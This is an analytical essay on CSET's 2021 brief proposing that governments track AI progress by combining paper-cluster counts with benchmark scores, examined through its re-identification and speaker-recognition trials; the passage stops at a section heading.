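# "Measuring AI Development": CSET's 2021 method for tracking AI research, and the case for governments to measure AI

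## What the report proposed and how its method works

In *Measuring AI Development*, Clark, Miller and Gelles (2021) proposed that the US government continuously track progress in artificial intelligence by counting research papers and looking at how well AI systems do on technical tests, and that it check each kind of evidence against the other. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, published their data brief for policymakers in December 2021. They tried the method on three topics: re-identification (recognising the same person or vehicle across different cameras), speaker recognition and image synthesis. The simple version of the method did not work for image synthesis.

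At CSET, Jack Clark was a non-resident research fellow, Kyle Miller a student research analyst and Rebecca Gelles a data scientist. Clark also worked in the industry that the brief proposes to measure, though its note on the authors identifies him only as a CSET fellow. His CSET biography lists him as a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic and a former policy director of OpenAI. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021), which made the general case for government monitoring in August 2021, already gave his affiliation as Anthropic.

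### The case for continuous measurement

In 2021, the US government tested AI only periodically, or when experts or an agency asked for a new test. Clark and colleagues wanted a system that would run continuously and cover "AI as a whole", whereas most existing efforts each served one policy purpose.

"Measuring AI Development" gives several examples of measurement that had already shaped the field. MNIST, a set of handwritten digits drawn from data of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, the federal agency for measurement and technical standards), gave researchers a simple common test and so a rough measure of how fast AI was advancing. A Pentagon innovation unit released xView, a collection of satellite images. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran contests for self-driving cars and robots. The report describes ImageNet, a large image collection from a Stanford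 project that was designed to be difficult for its time, as the most prominent example. Officials could use each of these to learn about one capability.

Clark had made the underlying complaint a year earlier, in an interview for Stanford HAI's *How Do Governments Track and Understand AI?* (2020). He compared AI with a car industry that had never standardised horsepower, in which one firm advertises an engine of 100,000 "foxpower" and another an engine of 700,000 "flypower".

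The closest forerunner was a programme called Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition (FUSE). The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence, ran it from 2010 to 2017, according to the brief. ODNI announced the programme publicly in September 2011 in *IARPA Launches New Program to Enable the Rapid Discovery of Emerging Technical Capabilities* (2011). IARPA's *Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition (FUSE)* sets out the programme's hypothesis that an emerging technology leaves discernible traces in public papers and patents. IARPA wanted software that would process this literature in English and Chinese, automatically nominate emerging technical terms, including novel ones, and supply the evidence for each nomination.

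Like FUSE, Clark and colleagues prefer continuous to ad hoc assessment, but they describe their aims as far more limited. IARPA intended FUSE to be a refined and fully automated system, whereas they offer a prototype that different users can adapt. Their method adds scores on technical tests and a body of literature in which software has already marked the papers about AI, neither of which FUSE had. However, FUSE's software was supposed to find the topics, while in the CSET trials an analyst names the topic at the outset. The method as tried can therefore follow a subject that somebody already suspects is important, but it does not search for new ones. CSET's database does have filters for fast-growing areas, which could supply candidates.

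The two projects also have people in common. Dewey Murdick managed FUSE at IARPA and later worked with the firm SciTech Strategies to help develop CSET's way of grouping papers, according to the *Documentation* for the grouped data on the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), CSET's public data platform. Researchers at SciTech Strategies had tried a related idea with IARPA money. In *Validating emerging topics in science and technology* (2013), Small, Boyack and Klavans sorted 18 million documents into more than 84,000 groups by their citations, combined this with a second model, and nominated 25 emerging topics for each year from 2007 to 2010. Iron-based superconductors ranked highest. As a check, they found that winners of recent scientific prizes turned up in such topics more often than comparable authors did, but they judged this evidence neither conclusive nor statistically significant.

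Clark and colleagues write in an endnote that none of the method's elements is new, and the improvement is meant to come from combining them. They also say they are not trying to forecast anything.

### Paper counts and benchmarks

Bibliometrics is the statistical study of how many publications there are, who wrote them, where, and who cites them. It suits AI because AI researchers publish a lot and quickly, often as preprints, which authors post on open servers such as arXiv without waiting for peer review. Its weakness is that a paper count measures activity, and a field can double its output while its systems get no better.

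The method therefore uses benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed dataset with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. For example, the dataset might be a set of photographs, and the score the share that a program labels correctly. The best scores over several years form a curve of progress. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the leading systems come so close to the maximum score that the curve flattens and the benchmark stops being informative.

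### How the Map of Science groups papers

The paper-counting half of the method depends on CSET's Map of Science, a database that combines roughly 90 percent of the world's scientific literature, by CSET's estimate. The Map sorts papers into research clusters, whose members cite one another more than they cite papers in other clusters. In September 2021 it held about 130 million papers, 1.4 billion citation links and 123,000 clusters.

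*AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth* (Rahkovsky, Toney and colleagues, 2021) explains how CSET built an earlier edition. The team began with 382.8 million records, many of them duplicates, from four databases: Web of Science, Dimensions, Microsoft Academic Graph and the China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI). They treated two records as one document if they agreed on at least three of six features, such as title, year and authors' surnames, and found further duplicates by comparing the wording of titles and abstracts. This left 237.6 million documents. More than half of these then dropped out, mostly because they had no visible citation links.

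The team then joined the roughly 55 million papers that both cite other papers and are cited themselves into a network. They ran the Leiden algorithm on it, which searches for the division of a network with the highest modularity. Modularity is the density of links inside the groups minus the density expected if papers were grouped at random. A resolution setting controls how finely the algorithm divides the network. Rahkovsky and colleagues tried 20 values and kept the one that came closest to an average of several hundred papers per cluster. Cluster size therefore reflects their choice rather than a natural boundary in science.

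This run produced 224,000 clusters. The team dissolved every cluster with fewer than 50 papers, because these were noisy and changed from run to run. They moved each paper from the dissolved clusters to the remaining cluster it had the most links with, and assigned papers that had only citations or only references in the same way. They ended with 104.9 million papers in 126,915 clusters.

The procedure does not use a paper's subject matter, and one of the team's quality checks suggests that the clusters follow subjects only loosely. The team took 1.6 million review articles, because a review usually surveys one coherent topic, and measured what share of the works each review cites are in the same cluster as the review. The average was about 24 percent. Reviews cite widely, and the check was meant to test whether the figure stayed nearly the same between runs, which it did. Still, many topics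 are likely to span several clusters. Clark and colleagues also warn that a cluster represents related research and that CSET did not design it to match a single topic.

For each cluster, the Map also gives the share of papers on AI, computer vision, language processing or robotics. A model trained on arXiv's subject tags assigns these labels to English-language papers, and keyword patterns identify the AI papers in Chinese. Clark and colleagues used the AI label to calculate their baseline, the growth of AI research overall.

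"Measuring AI Development" uses data retrieved in March 2021, seven months before the Map's public launch. At the launch, CSET announced that it had added arXiv and Papers with Code, a site that collects papers along with their code and test results. It had also added dissertations and conference papers from CNKI, which effectively doubled the number of Chinese publications. The March data probably lacked all of these additions, though it may have included preprints from the other databases.

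### From a topic to a comparison

An analyst first chooses a topic and decides which terms belong to it. For re-identification, Clark and colleagues grouped seven related labels, including vehicle re-identification and pedestrian tracking, as one topic. The analyst then reads about the field and picks 10 to 20 seed papers. These are highly cited works by prominent authors, from different years, that together cover every key part of the topic.

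The analyst then looks up the seeds in the Map to see which clusters they fall into. If one cluster holds nearly all of them, it can stand in for the topic. If they are scattered, the analyst has to combine clusters. Clark and colleagues used one cluster per topic to keep the demonstration simple, but they stress that several will sometimes be better or even necessary. They set no threshold for how many seeds a cluster must hold, but they recommend a spot-check, in which the analyst searches the cluster's titles for the topic's terms and scans neighbouring clusters to see whether the boundary makes sense.

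The authors suggest that non-experts could work in the other direction, by searching the Map for keywords, finding the most cited papers in the clusters that come up, and inspecting those papers by hand. *Staying Current with Emerging Technology Trends* (Probasco and Schoeberl, 2024) describes a later CSET method built on the same Map. That method avoids keywords because the choice of words can tilt the results toward what people already know. Picking seed papers by hand seems open to the same objection.

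Once the analyst has a cluster, they extract its metadata, the descriptive data attached to each paper, to find the number of papers and citations per year and the countries, organisations and authors involved. The brief calculates a country's share of output as its share of all country affiliations, not of papers. A paper by authors in Beijing and Boston, for example, adds one affiliation to China and one to the United States.

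The benchmark half of the method starts from the same cluster. The analyst searches its papers for a test that the field has in common, finds when researchers first used it, and charts how the best score has changed since. This work is manual and takes considerable expertise. Where a topic has no common benchmark, or only a saturated one, Clark and colleagues count that as a finding too, since officials then know where nobody can measure progress. In the trials they followed one benchmark for each topic. This is somewhat at odds with Clark's warning in the 2020 interview that a single performance score is likely to mislead. His example was a face recognition system that does reasonably well overall but oddly badly on one group of people. Clark and colleagues concede that experts often disagree about which dataset to use, and that a more rigorous version would track several.

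The analyst then checks whether scores rose as papers multiplied, and whether the countries that publish most also hold the records. Agreement makes both readings more credible, but disagreement is harder to interpret, because the most prolific country may not build the best systems, the best builders may publish little, or the analyst may have chosen the wrong cluster or benchmark. Clark and colleagues call the comparison a "sanity check", which seems about the right weight to give it. The two kinds of evidence are less independent than they look, since both come from published papers and both miss laboratories that keep their work secret.

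### Limits the authors admit

Clark and colleagues acknowledge that bibliometrics does not capture private or closed research. They also warn that a cluster may not cover a whole subject, and that the metadata can be overlapping, incomplete or unreliable, so someone has to review them by hand. They had to do a fair amount of this themselves. The same institution often appeared under several names, and about 20 percent of the re-identification papers and 25 percent of the speaker recognition papers had no record of what type of organisation their authors worked for.

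Rahkovsky and colleagues found no country for 40.6 million of the 104.9 million clustered papers in the Map. The gap was smaller among the well-connected papers that formed the core of the network, where about 10 million of 54.7 million, nearly a fifth, lacked a country.

"Measuring AI Development" also acknowledges that choosing the seed papers and the benchmark is subjective, and that neither choice could easily be automated in 2021. The report does not test how much a different analyst's seeds would have changed the results.

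### What they asked the government to do

Clark and colleagues leave open how much of this work the government should do itself. They think it should at least take the lead in organising and funding the private and academic groups that want to take part, and steer research toward areas that matter to policymakers. They make three recommendations.

One proposal in "Measuring AI Development" is that agencies add continuous analysis to the periodic tests they already run. The report's example is NIST's Face Recognition Vendor Test, which assesses deployed face recognition systems at intervals. NIST could supplement this test by updating paper counts "biannually", presumably twice a year, and benchmark scores every quarter. Policymakers could then see the gap between deployed systems and what researchers can demonstrate, and might get early warning of a major advance.

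The benchmark part of that schedule looks feasible. The paper counts are more of a problem because the Map's data lags, and ETO's *Documentation* for the Map still advises caution with data from the most recent one to two years. CSET also occasionally rebuilds the clusters from scratch, and Clark and colleagues expected later updates to alter theirs. In December 2025, CSET began grouping papers by the similarity of their titles and abstracts as well as by citations. ETO's *Big changes to the Map of Science* explains that citations alone had sometimes grouped very different subjects together. The nearly 92,000 new clusters do not match the old ones one to one, so the cluster numbers in the 2021 brief no longer identify the same groups of papers. An analyst can still count papers by year inside a current cluster, but a government that wanted a long, consistent series would have to keep its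 own fixed list of papers or redo the whole count after every rebuild.

Clark and colleagues also want a shared database like the Map, which the government would house or pay for and which DARPA, IARPA, the National Science Foundation, the National Institutes of Health and other agencies could use. Demand from several agencies would show its developers what to improve. They also propose a repository of benchmarks, perhaps under NIST or a consortium of public and private bodies. Its maintainers would add new benchmarks, flag saturated or short-lived ones, and identify technologies that matter for policy but have no benchmark. If the database and repository were linked, an analyst could retrieve a cluster along with the benchmark scores from its papers and skip much of the manual reading.

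The remaining recommendation is to open the system to outsiders. Governments already consult technical experts, and Clark and colleagues would give those experts access to the databases so that officials could get their insights as needed. They also suggest public "insight competitions", in which anyone could try to find something meaningful in the data.

Probasco and Schoeberl later tried a version of the expert review without the benchmarks. They found 34,387 clusters, out of 85,643, that contained papers with Defense Department affiliations, and used metadata to narrow these to a number they thought people could review, 20 or fewer. They sent the list to AI researchers who had worked extensively with the department and then led a discussion. The researchers relied mostly on a cluster's list of core and highly cited papers to work out what it was about.

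## Re-identification: the trial in which papers and test scores agreed

Re-identification software usually works on CCTV footage, and it has to handle new angles, changing light and people who walk behind things. It can follow someone through a network of cameras without establishing who they are, whereas a face recognition system compares a face with a database of known ones.

Clark and colleagues chose re-identification because governments could use it for surveillance. The software could do much of the work of people who now search CCTV footage by hand, making it cheaper for police to monitor large populations and work out who associates with whom. The owner of a shopping mall could use the same software to see how customers move around. Clark and colleagues therefore thought that organisations in both authoritarian and democratic countries had reasons to develop it.

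### Cluster #1419

Twelve of the 14 seed papers fell into a single research cluster, #1419 in the March 2021 version of the Map of Science. The other two were in a cluster on object detection and tracking that contained relatively little machine learning. Cluster #1419 held 3,282 papers from 2010 to 2020. CSET renumbered its clusters in August 2021, four months before the brief appeared, so the cluster's number was already out of date at publication.

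Clark and colleagues spot-checked the cluster's titles for eight terms. "Re-identification" appeared in 2,563 titles, or 78 percent of the cluster. The total in their table for all eight terms is 4,963, which is more than the number of papers because the terms overlap. A title containing "person re-identification" counts once for that phrase and again for "re-identification". At most 2,576 titles contain any of the terms, which is the 2,563 plus 4 for "pedestrian tracking" and 9 for "pedestrian retrieval".

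The search shows that most of the cluster is about re-identification, but not that most re-identification research is in the cluster. The main evidence for the second claim is that 12 of the 14 seeds are in it. The seeds are a rather lopsided sample. Half date from 2020, none are from before 2015, and all 14 are about people, although the topic includes vehicles. The cluster has 157 titles containing "vehicle re-identification", but the seeds are no help in estimating how many more such papers are in other clusters.

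### Growth, and a baseline that looks wrong

The cluster's output rose from 27 papers in 2010 to 799 in 2020, almost a thirtyfold increase. Solving 27 × (1 + g)^10 = 799 for the average annual growth rate g gives g ≈ 0.40, the 40 percent a year that Clark and colleagues report.

For comparison, "Measuring AI Development" puts the growth of AI research as a whole at 27 percent a year, but this figure seems to be wrong. Its graph shows 141,000 AI papers in 2010 and 271,000 in 2020, which is growth of about 7 percent a year. At 27 percent, there would have been more than 1.5 million papers in 2020.

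The graph is more likely to be right than the growth rate. It gives figures for six of the eleven years. If these are for every second year, and we interpolate linearly between them, the total is about 2.01 million papers, close to the 2,015,541 in the brief's table. Other work with CSET's data also suggests slower growth. Stanford's AI Index (2024) shows AI publications rising from about 88,000 in 2010 to more than 240,000 in 2022, or roughly 9 percent a year. Its lower starting figure suggests a different way of counting, but the growth rate is similar. In *Trends in AI Research for the Visual Surveillance of Populations*, Acharya, Langenkamp and Dunham (2022) found that China's English-language AI output grew by about 14 percent a year from 2015 to 2019, slightly faster than the world's.

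The 7 percent is a calculation from the brief's figures, not an official correction. CSET's web page for the brief had no correction notice in August 2026.

The mistake does not hurt Clark and colleagues' argument that re-identification research grew faster than AI research, since the gap is wider at 40 percent a year against 7 than at 40 against 27. Re-identification's share of AI papers rose from about one in 5,200 to one in 340. The comparison is a little rough, because the AI total includes papers without citation links, which the Map leaves out of its clusters. It is also much easier to grow at 40 percent a year from 27 papers than from 141,000.

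Growth levelled off in 2020. In an endnote, Clark and colleagues suggest that the pandemic was responsible because it changed the dates of conferences, where about 41 percent of the cluster's papers came out. They add that the March 2021 data may not have included all the papers from 2020. Both explanations are plausible, but research may also have really slowed. A second count a year or two later could have shown whether it had.

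### Who wrote the papers

China had 58 percent of the cluster's country affiliations, followed by the United States with 13 percent, the UK with 6, Australia with 5 and Italy with 4. China's share of AI research as a whole was 27 percent. It had pulled ahead of every other country in re-identification by 2013, and its lead over the United States widened to about five to one in 2019. The Chinese Academy of Sciences alone had 253 papers. Nine of the top 20 authors worked in China and one in the United States.

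Papers with Chinese affiliations received 60 percent of the cluster's citations, American ones 24 percent, British 14, Australian 13 and Italian 8. These figures add up to 119 percent, probably because a citation to a joint paper is counted once for each country involved but only once in the total. The affiliation shares cannot exceed 100 percent, because they are divided by the total number of affiliations.

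The two sets of shares are therefore not directly comparable, but Clark and colleagues compare them and conclude that American papers received more citations than their number would suggest, and Chinese papers about as many. The American result probably holds, but the Chinese one is doubtful. If the average paper had authors in 1.2 countries, for example, a 58 percent share of affiliations would mean that about 70 percent of papers had a Chinese affiliation, and those papers received only 60 percent of the citations. Missing data might explain part of the shortfall, since at least 88 papers from the Chinese database CNKI had no citation figures.

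National labels also obscure much cooperation. Researchers in San Antonio, at Microsoft and at Tsinghua University in Beijing together wrote the cluster's most cited paper. Microsoft's authors received 5 percent of all citations, but the company does much of its re-identification research in Beijing.

### The benchmark and its scores

To find out whether the systems had improved too, Clark and colleagues tracked scores on a benchmark called MSMT17. Researchers at Peking University and the University of Texas at San Antonio introduced it in 2017 and meant it to be harder than existing tests. It contains 126,441 images of 4,101 people, taken by 12 outdoor and 3 indoor cameras. Researchers train a system on about a quarter of the images. For each of 11,659 query images, the system then ranks 82,161 other images by how likely they are to show the same person.

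The score is mean average precision (mAP). Balasubramanian (2026), in *Person Re-ID in 2025*, sets out the standard formula. For one query with K correct images in the gallery, average precision is

AP = (1/K) × the sum of P(k) over every rank k that holds a correct image,

where P(k) is the share of the first k images that are correct. Suppose there are two correct images and the system ranks them first and fourth. At rank one, one image out of one is correct, so precision is 1. At rank four, two out of four are correct, so precision is 0.5. The average is 0.75. The mean over all queries, multiplied by 100, is the mAP.

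Rank-1 accuracy, a simpler measure than mAP, is the share of searches in which the top image is correct. It is usually much higher than mAP, so a system with an mAP of 69 usually puts the right person first in well over 69 percent of searches. With one set-up, for example, a 2021 system called TransReID had an mAP of 67.4 and a rank-1 accuracy of 85.3 percent.

Clark and colleagues selected five papers with scores on MSMT17:

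| Date | System | mAP | Countries of the authors' organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2018 | GLAD | 34.0 | China, United States |
| August 2019 | ABD-Net | 60.8 | United States, China |
| September 2020 | MPN | 62.7 | China, Australia |
| February 2021 | Deep Miner | 67.3 | France |
| March 2021 | TransReID | 69.4 | China |

The score doubled in two and a half years, but about three quarters of the gain came in the first year. From August 2019 to March 2021, the best score in the brief's table rose by only 8.6 points. The starting score of 34.0 comes from the dataset's creators, who wanted to show that their test was difficult, and other systems of the time did better. *FM-ReID* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists a 2018 system at 40.4 and a 2019 one at 52.9, which make the early rise look less sudden.

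Paper counts and test scores both rose quickly up to 2019. In 2020, the number of papers levelled off and the score rose by less than two points. The two series overlap for only about three years, so their similarity is weak evidence of a link.

### Can five papers confirm a ranking?

Clark and colleagues also say that the scores corroborate the country ranking. They count three of the five papers as having Chinese affiliations in the main text and four in an appendix. Their table supports the count of four. Two papers have American affiliations, and both also have Chinese ones.

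Five papers are too few to confirm much. Even if only half of the field's leading papers had a Chinese affiliation, a random five would include four or more such papers nearly one time in five. These five were also not random, since Clark and colleagues picked them from a larger number. One reports the creators' opening score. Another, the MPN paper, was one of the seeds that led to the cluster, so it is hardly independent evidence about it.

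The table fits the view that Chinese researchers were at the front of the field, but it gives little reason to put the United States second. No purely American team appears in it, while a French team with no Chinese or American partners reached 67.3, even though France was not among the cluster's top five countries. Clark and colleagues concede that a fuller assessment would be needed to establish how closely the benchmark results follow the paper counts.

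### A count by another method

In January 2022, CSET published a better check on the paper counts. Acharya and colleagues studied research on six kinds of visual surveillance, including person re-identification. They trained a language model to recognise the names of research tasks in titles and abstracts, rather than using clusters, and ran it on English-language computer vision papers from 2015 to 2019. They divided each paper equally among the countries involved, so a joint Chinese and American paper counted as half a paper for each country.

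A search for papers on person re-identification found 150 from 2015 and almost 600 from 2019, which is growth of about 41 percent a year. China produced 56 percent of these papers over the whole period and almost two thirds in 2019. Both results are very close to those from cluster #1419. The search was imperfect because it included the term "person detection", which can mean just finding people in an image. The search and the cluster also both drew on CSET's merged collection of papers, so a gap there would affect both. Still, the agreement makes it unlikely that the growth or the Chinese lead resulted from how the Map drew one cluster.

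China's share of re-identification papers was so far above its share of AI research that Clark and colleagues took it as a sign that Chinese organisations "may have a particular interest in re-identification". In their 2022 study, Acharya and colleagues show that computer vision is a fairer comparison. It made up 39 percent of China's AI papers in 2019, against 30 percent worldwide, and China already produced more than a third of all computer vision research. Surveillance topics accounted for 6 percent of Chinese computer vision papers, close to the world average. China's 56 percent share of re-identification papers still stands out, though by less than the comparison with all AI research suggests.

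Acharya and colleagues also warn that even perfect publication data could not show what a country can do. That depends on how many cameras it has installed, how well its government can combine data from different sources, and whether citizens and institutions can resist.

### MSMT17 since 2021

The brief's curve was already out of date when the brief was published in December 2021. A month earlier, *Self-Supervised Pre-Training for Transformer-Based Person Re-Identification* (2021) had reported an mAP of 75.0. *PersonMAE* (2023) reported 79.8, *PersonViT* reported 80.8 in August 2024, and *CLIP-SCGI* reported 88.2 in October 2024.

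Clark and colleagues had asked whether re-identification would stagnate or benefit from further breakthroughs in computer vision. It benefited, since many later systems adapt a large general-purpose model or learn first from LUPerson, a collection of 4.18 million unlabelled images of people. Hu and colleagues found that a small version of their system scored 54.2 after learning from 3 percent of the collection and 74.3 after learning from all of it.

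The record in late 2026 is hard to establish. *ReIDMamba* (2025) presents a score of 70.6 as 1.2 points above the best earlier systems of the two main types. That implies a previous best of 69.4, which was already the top score in the brief in March 2021. In September 2026 Li and colleagues reported 79.8, the highest score in their table, but the table leaves out both PersonViT and CLIP-SCGI. The 88.2 is also a little odd, because on another standard test, DukeMTMC-reID, *CLIP-SCGI* reports 81.6 for the same system, slightly below the 82.5 it lists for an older system called CLIP-ReID. The best systems probably score between 80 and 88. An agency that updated its scores every quarter, as Clark and colleagues recommend, would need somebody to judge which results to accept.

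A high score on MSMT17 is also weak evidence of how well a system would do elsewhere. Balasubramanian compared 11 models on nine datasets. After training on MSMT17, CLIP-ReID scored 66.2 on that benchmark, well below the 73.4 that other papers list for it. It scored 50.6 on images from a university campus, 38.6 on footage from an underground station and 7.9 on photographs of celebrities. A police force that connected such a system to its own cameras would probably get results well below the published ones, unless it first trained the system on its own footage.

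## Speaker recognition and image synthesis: the trials that exposed the method's limits

Speaker recognition software identifies who is talking, whereas speech recognition turns the words into text. A security system can use speaker recognition to check a voice before opening a door, and an intelligence agency could use it to search phone recordings for particular people on a scale that human listeners could not manage. Clark and colleagues thought the intelligence use deserved policymakers' attention. In the re-identification trial, China had led in both papers and test scores. In the speaker recognition trial, different countries led on the two measures, although much of the disagreement comes from the scores that Clark and colleagues picked.

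### Cluster #6855

All 15 seed papers, two of which are versions of the same paper, fell into a single research cluster, #6855, which held 1,938 papers from 2010 to 2020. This is a cleaner result than for re-identification. A search of the cluster's titles for five terms, such as "speaker verification", found 1,335 matches, so at most 69 percent of the titles contain one of the terms. The share of relevant papers is probably higher, since even one of the seeds, on detecting fake voices, has none of the terms in its title.

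The cluster grew from 26 papers in 2010 to 370 in 2020. Clark and colleagues put the growth at 33 percent a year, though these two figures work out to about 30 percent. Both rates are far above that of AI research as a whole, which grew about 7 percent a year by the brief's counts.

The United States had 24 percent of the cluster's country affiliations and China had 22 percent, followed by India with 6 percent and the Czech Republic and Japan with 4 percent each. Citations were spread much less evenly, with 48 percent going to American papers, 15 percent to Canadian, 14 percent to French, 11 percent to Chinese (10 in the brief's text) and 7 percent to British.

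China's share of citations is low partly because its output caught up with America's only around 2015, and older papers have had longer to collect citations. The most cited paper in the cluster, from 2011, had authors in France, the United States and Canada, so every citation to it counts for all three. Neither Canada nor France is in the top five for papers, and this paper may account for much of their citations. The citation shares are better evidence of who did the field's early, influential work than of who led it in 2021.

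### The equal error rate

Clark and colleagues used scores on VoxCeleb, a collection of celebrity speech that University of Oxford researchers took from YouTube. The first version, from 2017, has more than 150,000 clips of 1,251 people, and the second has over a million clips of 6,112 people. In the basic test, a system has to decide whether the two clips in each of 37,720 pairs come from the same person. *The SpeakIn System for VoxCeleb Speaker Recognition Challange 2021* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2021) reports that the test includes only 40 speakers.

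The system gives each pair a similarity score s and accepts the pair as a match if s is above a threshold θ. Chung, Nagrani and colleagues (2019), in *VoxSRC 2019*, define the two possible errors as

false rejection rate = P(s < θ, given the same speaker)

false acceptance rate = P(s > θ, given different speakers).

A higher threshold lets in fewer impostors but turns away more genuine matches. At some threshold the two rates are equal, and their common value is the equal error rate (EER). Lower is better. The brief has six scores:

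| Date | EER (%) | Organisation |
|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | 7.80 | University of Oxford |
| June 2018 | 4.19 | University of Oxford |
| May 2019 | 3.22 | University of Oxford |
| October 2019 | 2.87 | University of Oxford |
| October 2020 | 0.56 | Ghent University |
| September 2021 | 0.52 | SpeakIn Technologies, China |

Even an EER as low as 0.52 percent would cause problems in a large search. If an agency compared one suspect's voice with a million recordings of other people, the system would produce about 5,200 false matches at this setting. If the archive also held 100 recordings of the suspect, the system would find nearly all of them, but about 98 percent of its matches would still be wrong. The agency could raise the threshold to reduce false matches, but the system would then miss more of the suspect's recordings.

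The main contest in the annual VoxCeleb challenge ranked its entrants by EER in 2019, but from 2020 it used a cost that assumes only 5 percent of comparisons are genuine matches:

cost = 0.05 × false rejection rate + 0.95 × false acceptance rate.

A percentage point of false acceptances therefore counts 19 times as much as a point of false rejections. The choice of measure can change how teams rank. Brown, Huh and colleagues (2022) report in *VoxSRC 2021* that a Chinese team came second in the 2021 contest with an EER of 2.84 percent, ahead of Ghent, which had a lower EER of 2.27 percent.

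### How much of the fall was progress?

The largest proportional drop in the series, from 2.87 to 0.56 percent, occurs where the series switches from the Oxford group's results to those of the challenge's entrants, and it overstates the field's progress that year. *BUT System Description to VoxCeleb Speaker Recognition Challenge 2019* (Zeinali, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reported 1.02 percent on a cleaned version of the basic test in October 2019, the same month as Oxford's 2.87. The system, from Brno University of Technology in the Czech Republic, combined four neural networks, one of which alone reached 1.31 percent. If the series had included Brno's result, the error rate would have roughly halved between 2019 and 2020, which is still fast.

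The last two points have problems too. The 0.52 is the score of a single baseline network, the weakest of three that SpeakIn reported on the final 2021 test. The company's winning entry combined nine networks and scored 0.42 on the basic test. The 7 percent gap between the brief's two scores, 0.56 and 0.52, is also probably too small to mean anything. *The VoxCeleb Speaker Recognition Challenge* (Huh, Chung and colleagues, 2024) reports 95 percent confidence intervals for leading entries on another VoxCeleb test, and on average the interval was 24 percent as wide as the error rate.

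The challenge's results gave a better record of progress. The organisers wrote a new test each year but kept all the 2019 pairs in it, so winners from different years were tested on some of the same pairs. On those pairs, the winning error rate among teams that trained only on VoxCeleb fell rapidly, from 1.42 percent in 2019 to 0.83 percent in 2020 and 0.57 percent in 2021. This measure does not depend on which papers an analyst picks.

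The papers behind the last two points also report results on harder material. One list contains only pairs who share a nationality and gender. For the 2020 challenge, the organisers added speech from films, in which actors disguise their voices and show more emotion, and for 2021 they added more languages. Thienpondt, Desplanques and Demuynck (2020), in *The IDLAB VoxSRC-20 Submission*, describe the Ghent system, and Zhao and colleagues describe SpeakIn's:

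| System | Basic test, EER (%) | Same nationality and gender | Challenge pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghent, one network | 0.56 | 1.57 | 2.59 (2020 practice set) |
| SpeakIn, one network | 0.52 | 1.12 | 2.89 (2021 final test) |
| SpeakIn, nine networks | 0.42 | 0.89 | 1.85 (2021 final test) |

Ghent's winning entry combined ten networks and still had an error rate of 3.73 percent on the final 2020 test. SpeakIn's single network made five to six times as many errors on the 2021 test as on the basic one. At that rate, the imaginary search above would return 28,900 false matches instead of 5,200. A policymaker who saw only the brief's graph would have had a much more favorable view of the technology than the engineers who built it.

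### Papers and records in different countries

The record holders in the brief's series are British, Belgian and Chinese. Britain was outside the cluster's top five for papers, Belgium was outside the top five for both papers and citations, and the United States led both lists but held no records. Clark and colleagues conclude that the scores neither confirm nor invalidate the paper counts. They see the mismatch as a reason to use both measures, each as a check on the other. They also recommend counting the second- and third-place teams, which included American and Chinese ones, and note that some researchers may test systems on VoxCeleb without publishing the results.

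If the runners-up are counted too, the number of papers would have been a fair guide to most of the results in 2019 and 2021. For the first challenge, in 2019, Chung and colleagues list Brno first, Johns Hopkins University second and Microsoft's American headquarters third among teams that used only the official training data. Brno and Johns Hopkins were two of the four organisations that ranked in the cluster's top ten for both papers and citations. In 2021, Chinese teams came first and second, and Ghent came third.

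The series is poor evidence that Britain led the field, because the people who build a dataset naturally publish the first scores on it, and two of Oxford's four papers were also among the seeds that led to the cluster. Ghent is an exception. It won in 2020 even though Belgium barely appears in the paper counts, and a government that relied on those counts alone would probably have overlooked Ghent.

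The VoxCeleb challenge also gives an incomplete picture of the field. In 2021 one track allowed any training data, yet the top two teams used only VoxCeleb. Brown and colleagues suggest that new training methods may have made up for the lack of extra data, or that industrial laboratories with very large datasets did not take part. The brief also did not use the speaker recognition evaluations that NIST, a US government agency, has run since 1996. *The 2021 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (Sadjadi, Greenberg and colleagues, 2022) reports that 23 organisations in 15 teams took part in the 2021 round. Those results would have given CSET a second ranking to compare with VoxCeleb's.

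### Saturation

Clark and colleagues recognised that scores on VoxCeleb had little room left to improve, and compared it with GLUE and SuperGLUE, two tests of language understanding. GLUE averages a system's results on a set of language tasks. Its best scores in the brief's graph are 80.5, 88.4, 89.9, 90.3 and 90.6, so the gains shrink from 7.9 points to 0.3. GLUE's creators responded with SuperGLUE, a harder set, on which the best score rose from 71.5 to 90.6 in about two years, matching GLUE's by 2021.

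When scores on a saturated benchmark level off, the systems may keep improving in ways that the test can't measure. For example, VoxCeleb's 2022 challenge added pairs in which one person speaks at very different ages, and pairs in which two people speak in the same recording, with the same background noise. Huh and colleagues compared that year's winner with a simple baseline system. On the ordinary pairs from 2019, the two had similar error rates, 0.90 percent for the winner and 1.47 percent for the baseline. When both kinds of hard pair replaced the ordinary ones, the winner's rate rose to 2.07 percent and the baseline's to 9.27 percent.

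When systems make very few errors, mistakes in the test itself start to matter. Huh and colleagues examined the pairs in the 2019 test that all the leading teams of 2022 and 2023 got wrong. Sixteen were labeled "same speaker", and 12 of those labels were wrong because the clips came from siblings or from different people with the same name. The researchers consider the effect small, since 12 pairs are only 0.006 percent of the test. But only about 8,300 of the 208,008 pairs, or 4 percent, are same-speaker pairs. The best entry, with an error rate of 0.47 percent, would have missed about 39 of these, so bad labels could account for nearly a third of those misses.

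That entry won the open track in 2023, the challenge's last year. Among teams restricted to VoxCeleb's training data, no leading entry after 2021 beat SpeakIn's 0.57 percent on the 2019 pairs.

Harder tests make it difficult to compare scores over many years. Wang, Tong and colleagues (2021), in *XMUSPEECH System for VoxCeleb Speaker Recognition Challenge 2021*, found that the previous year's best system was no longer competitive on the new test. An agency that joined each year's winning scores into one series would see the error rate rise from 1.42 percent in 2019 to 3.73 percent in 2020, and might conclude that the technology had got worse. Keeping the old pairs inside the new test, as the VoxCeleb organisers did, avoids this problem and takes little effort.

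### What a score can support

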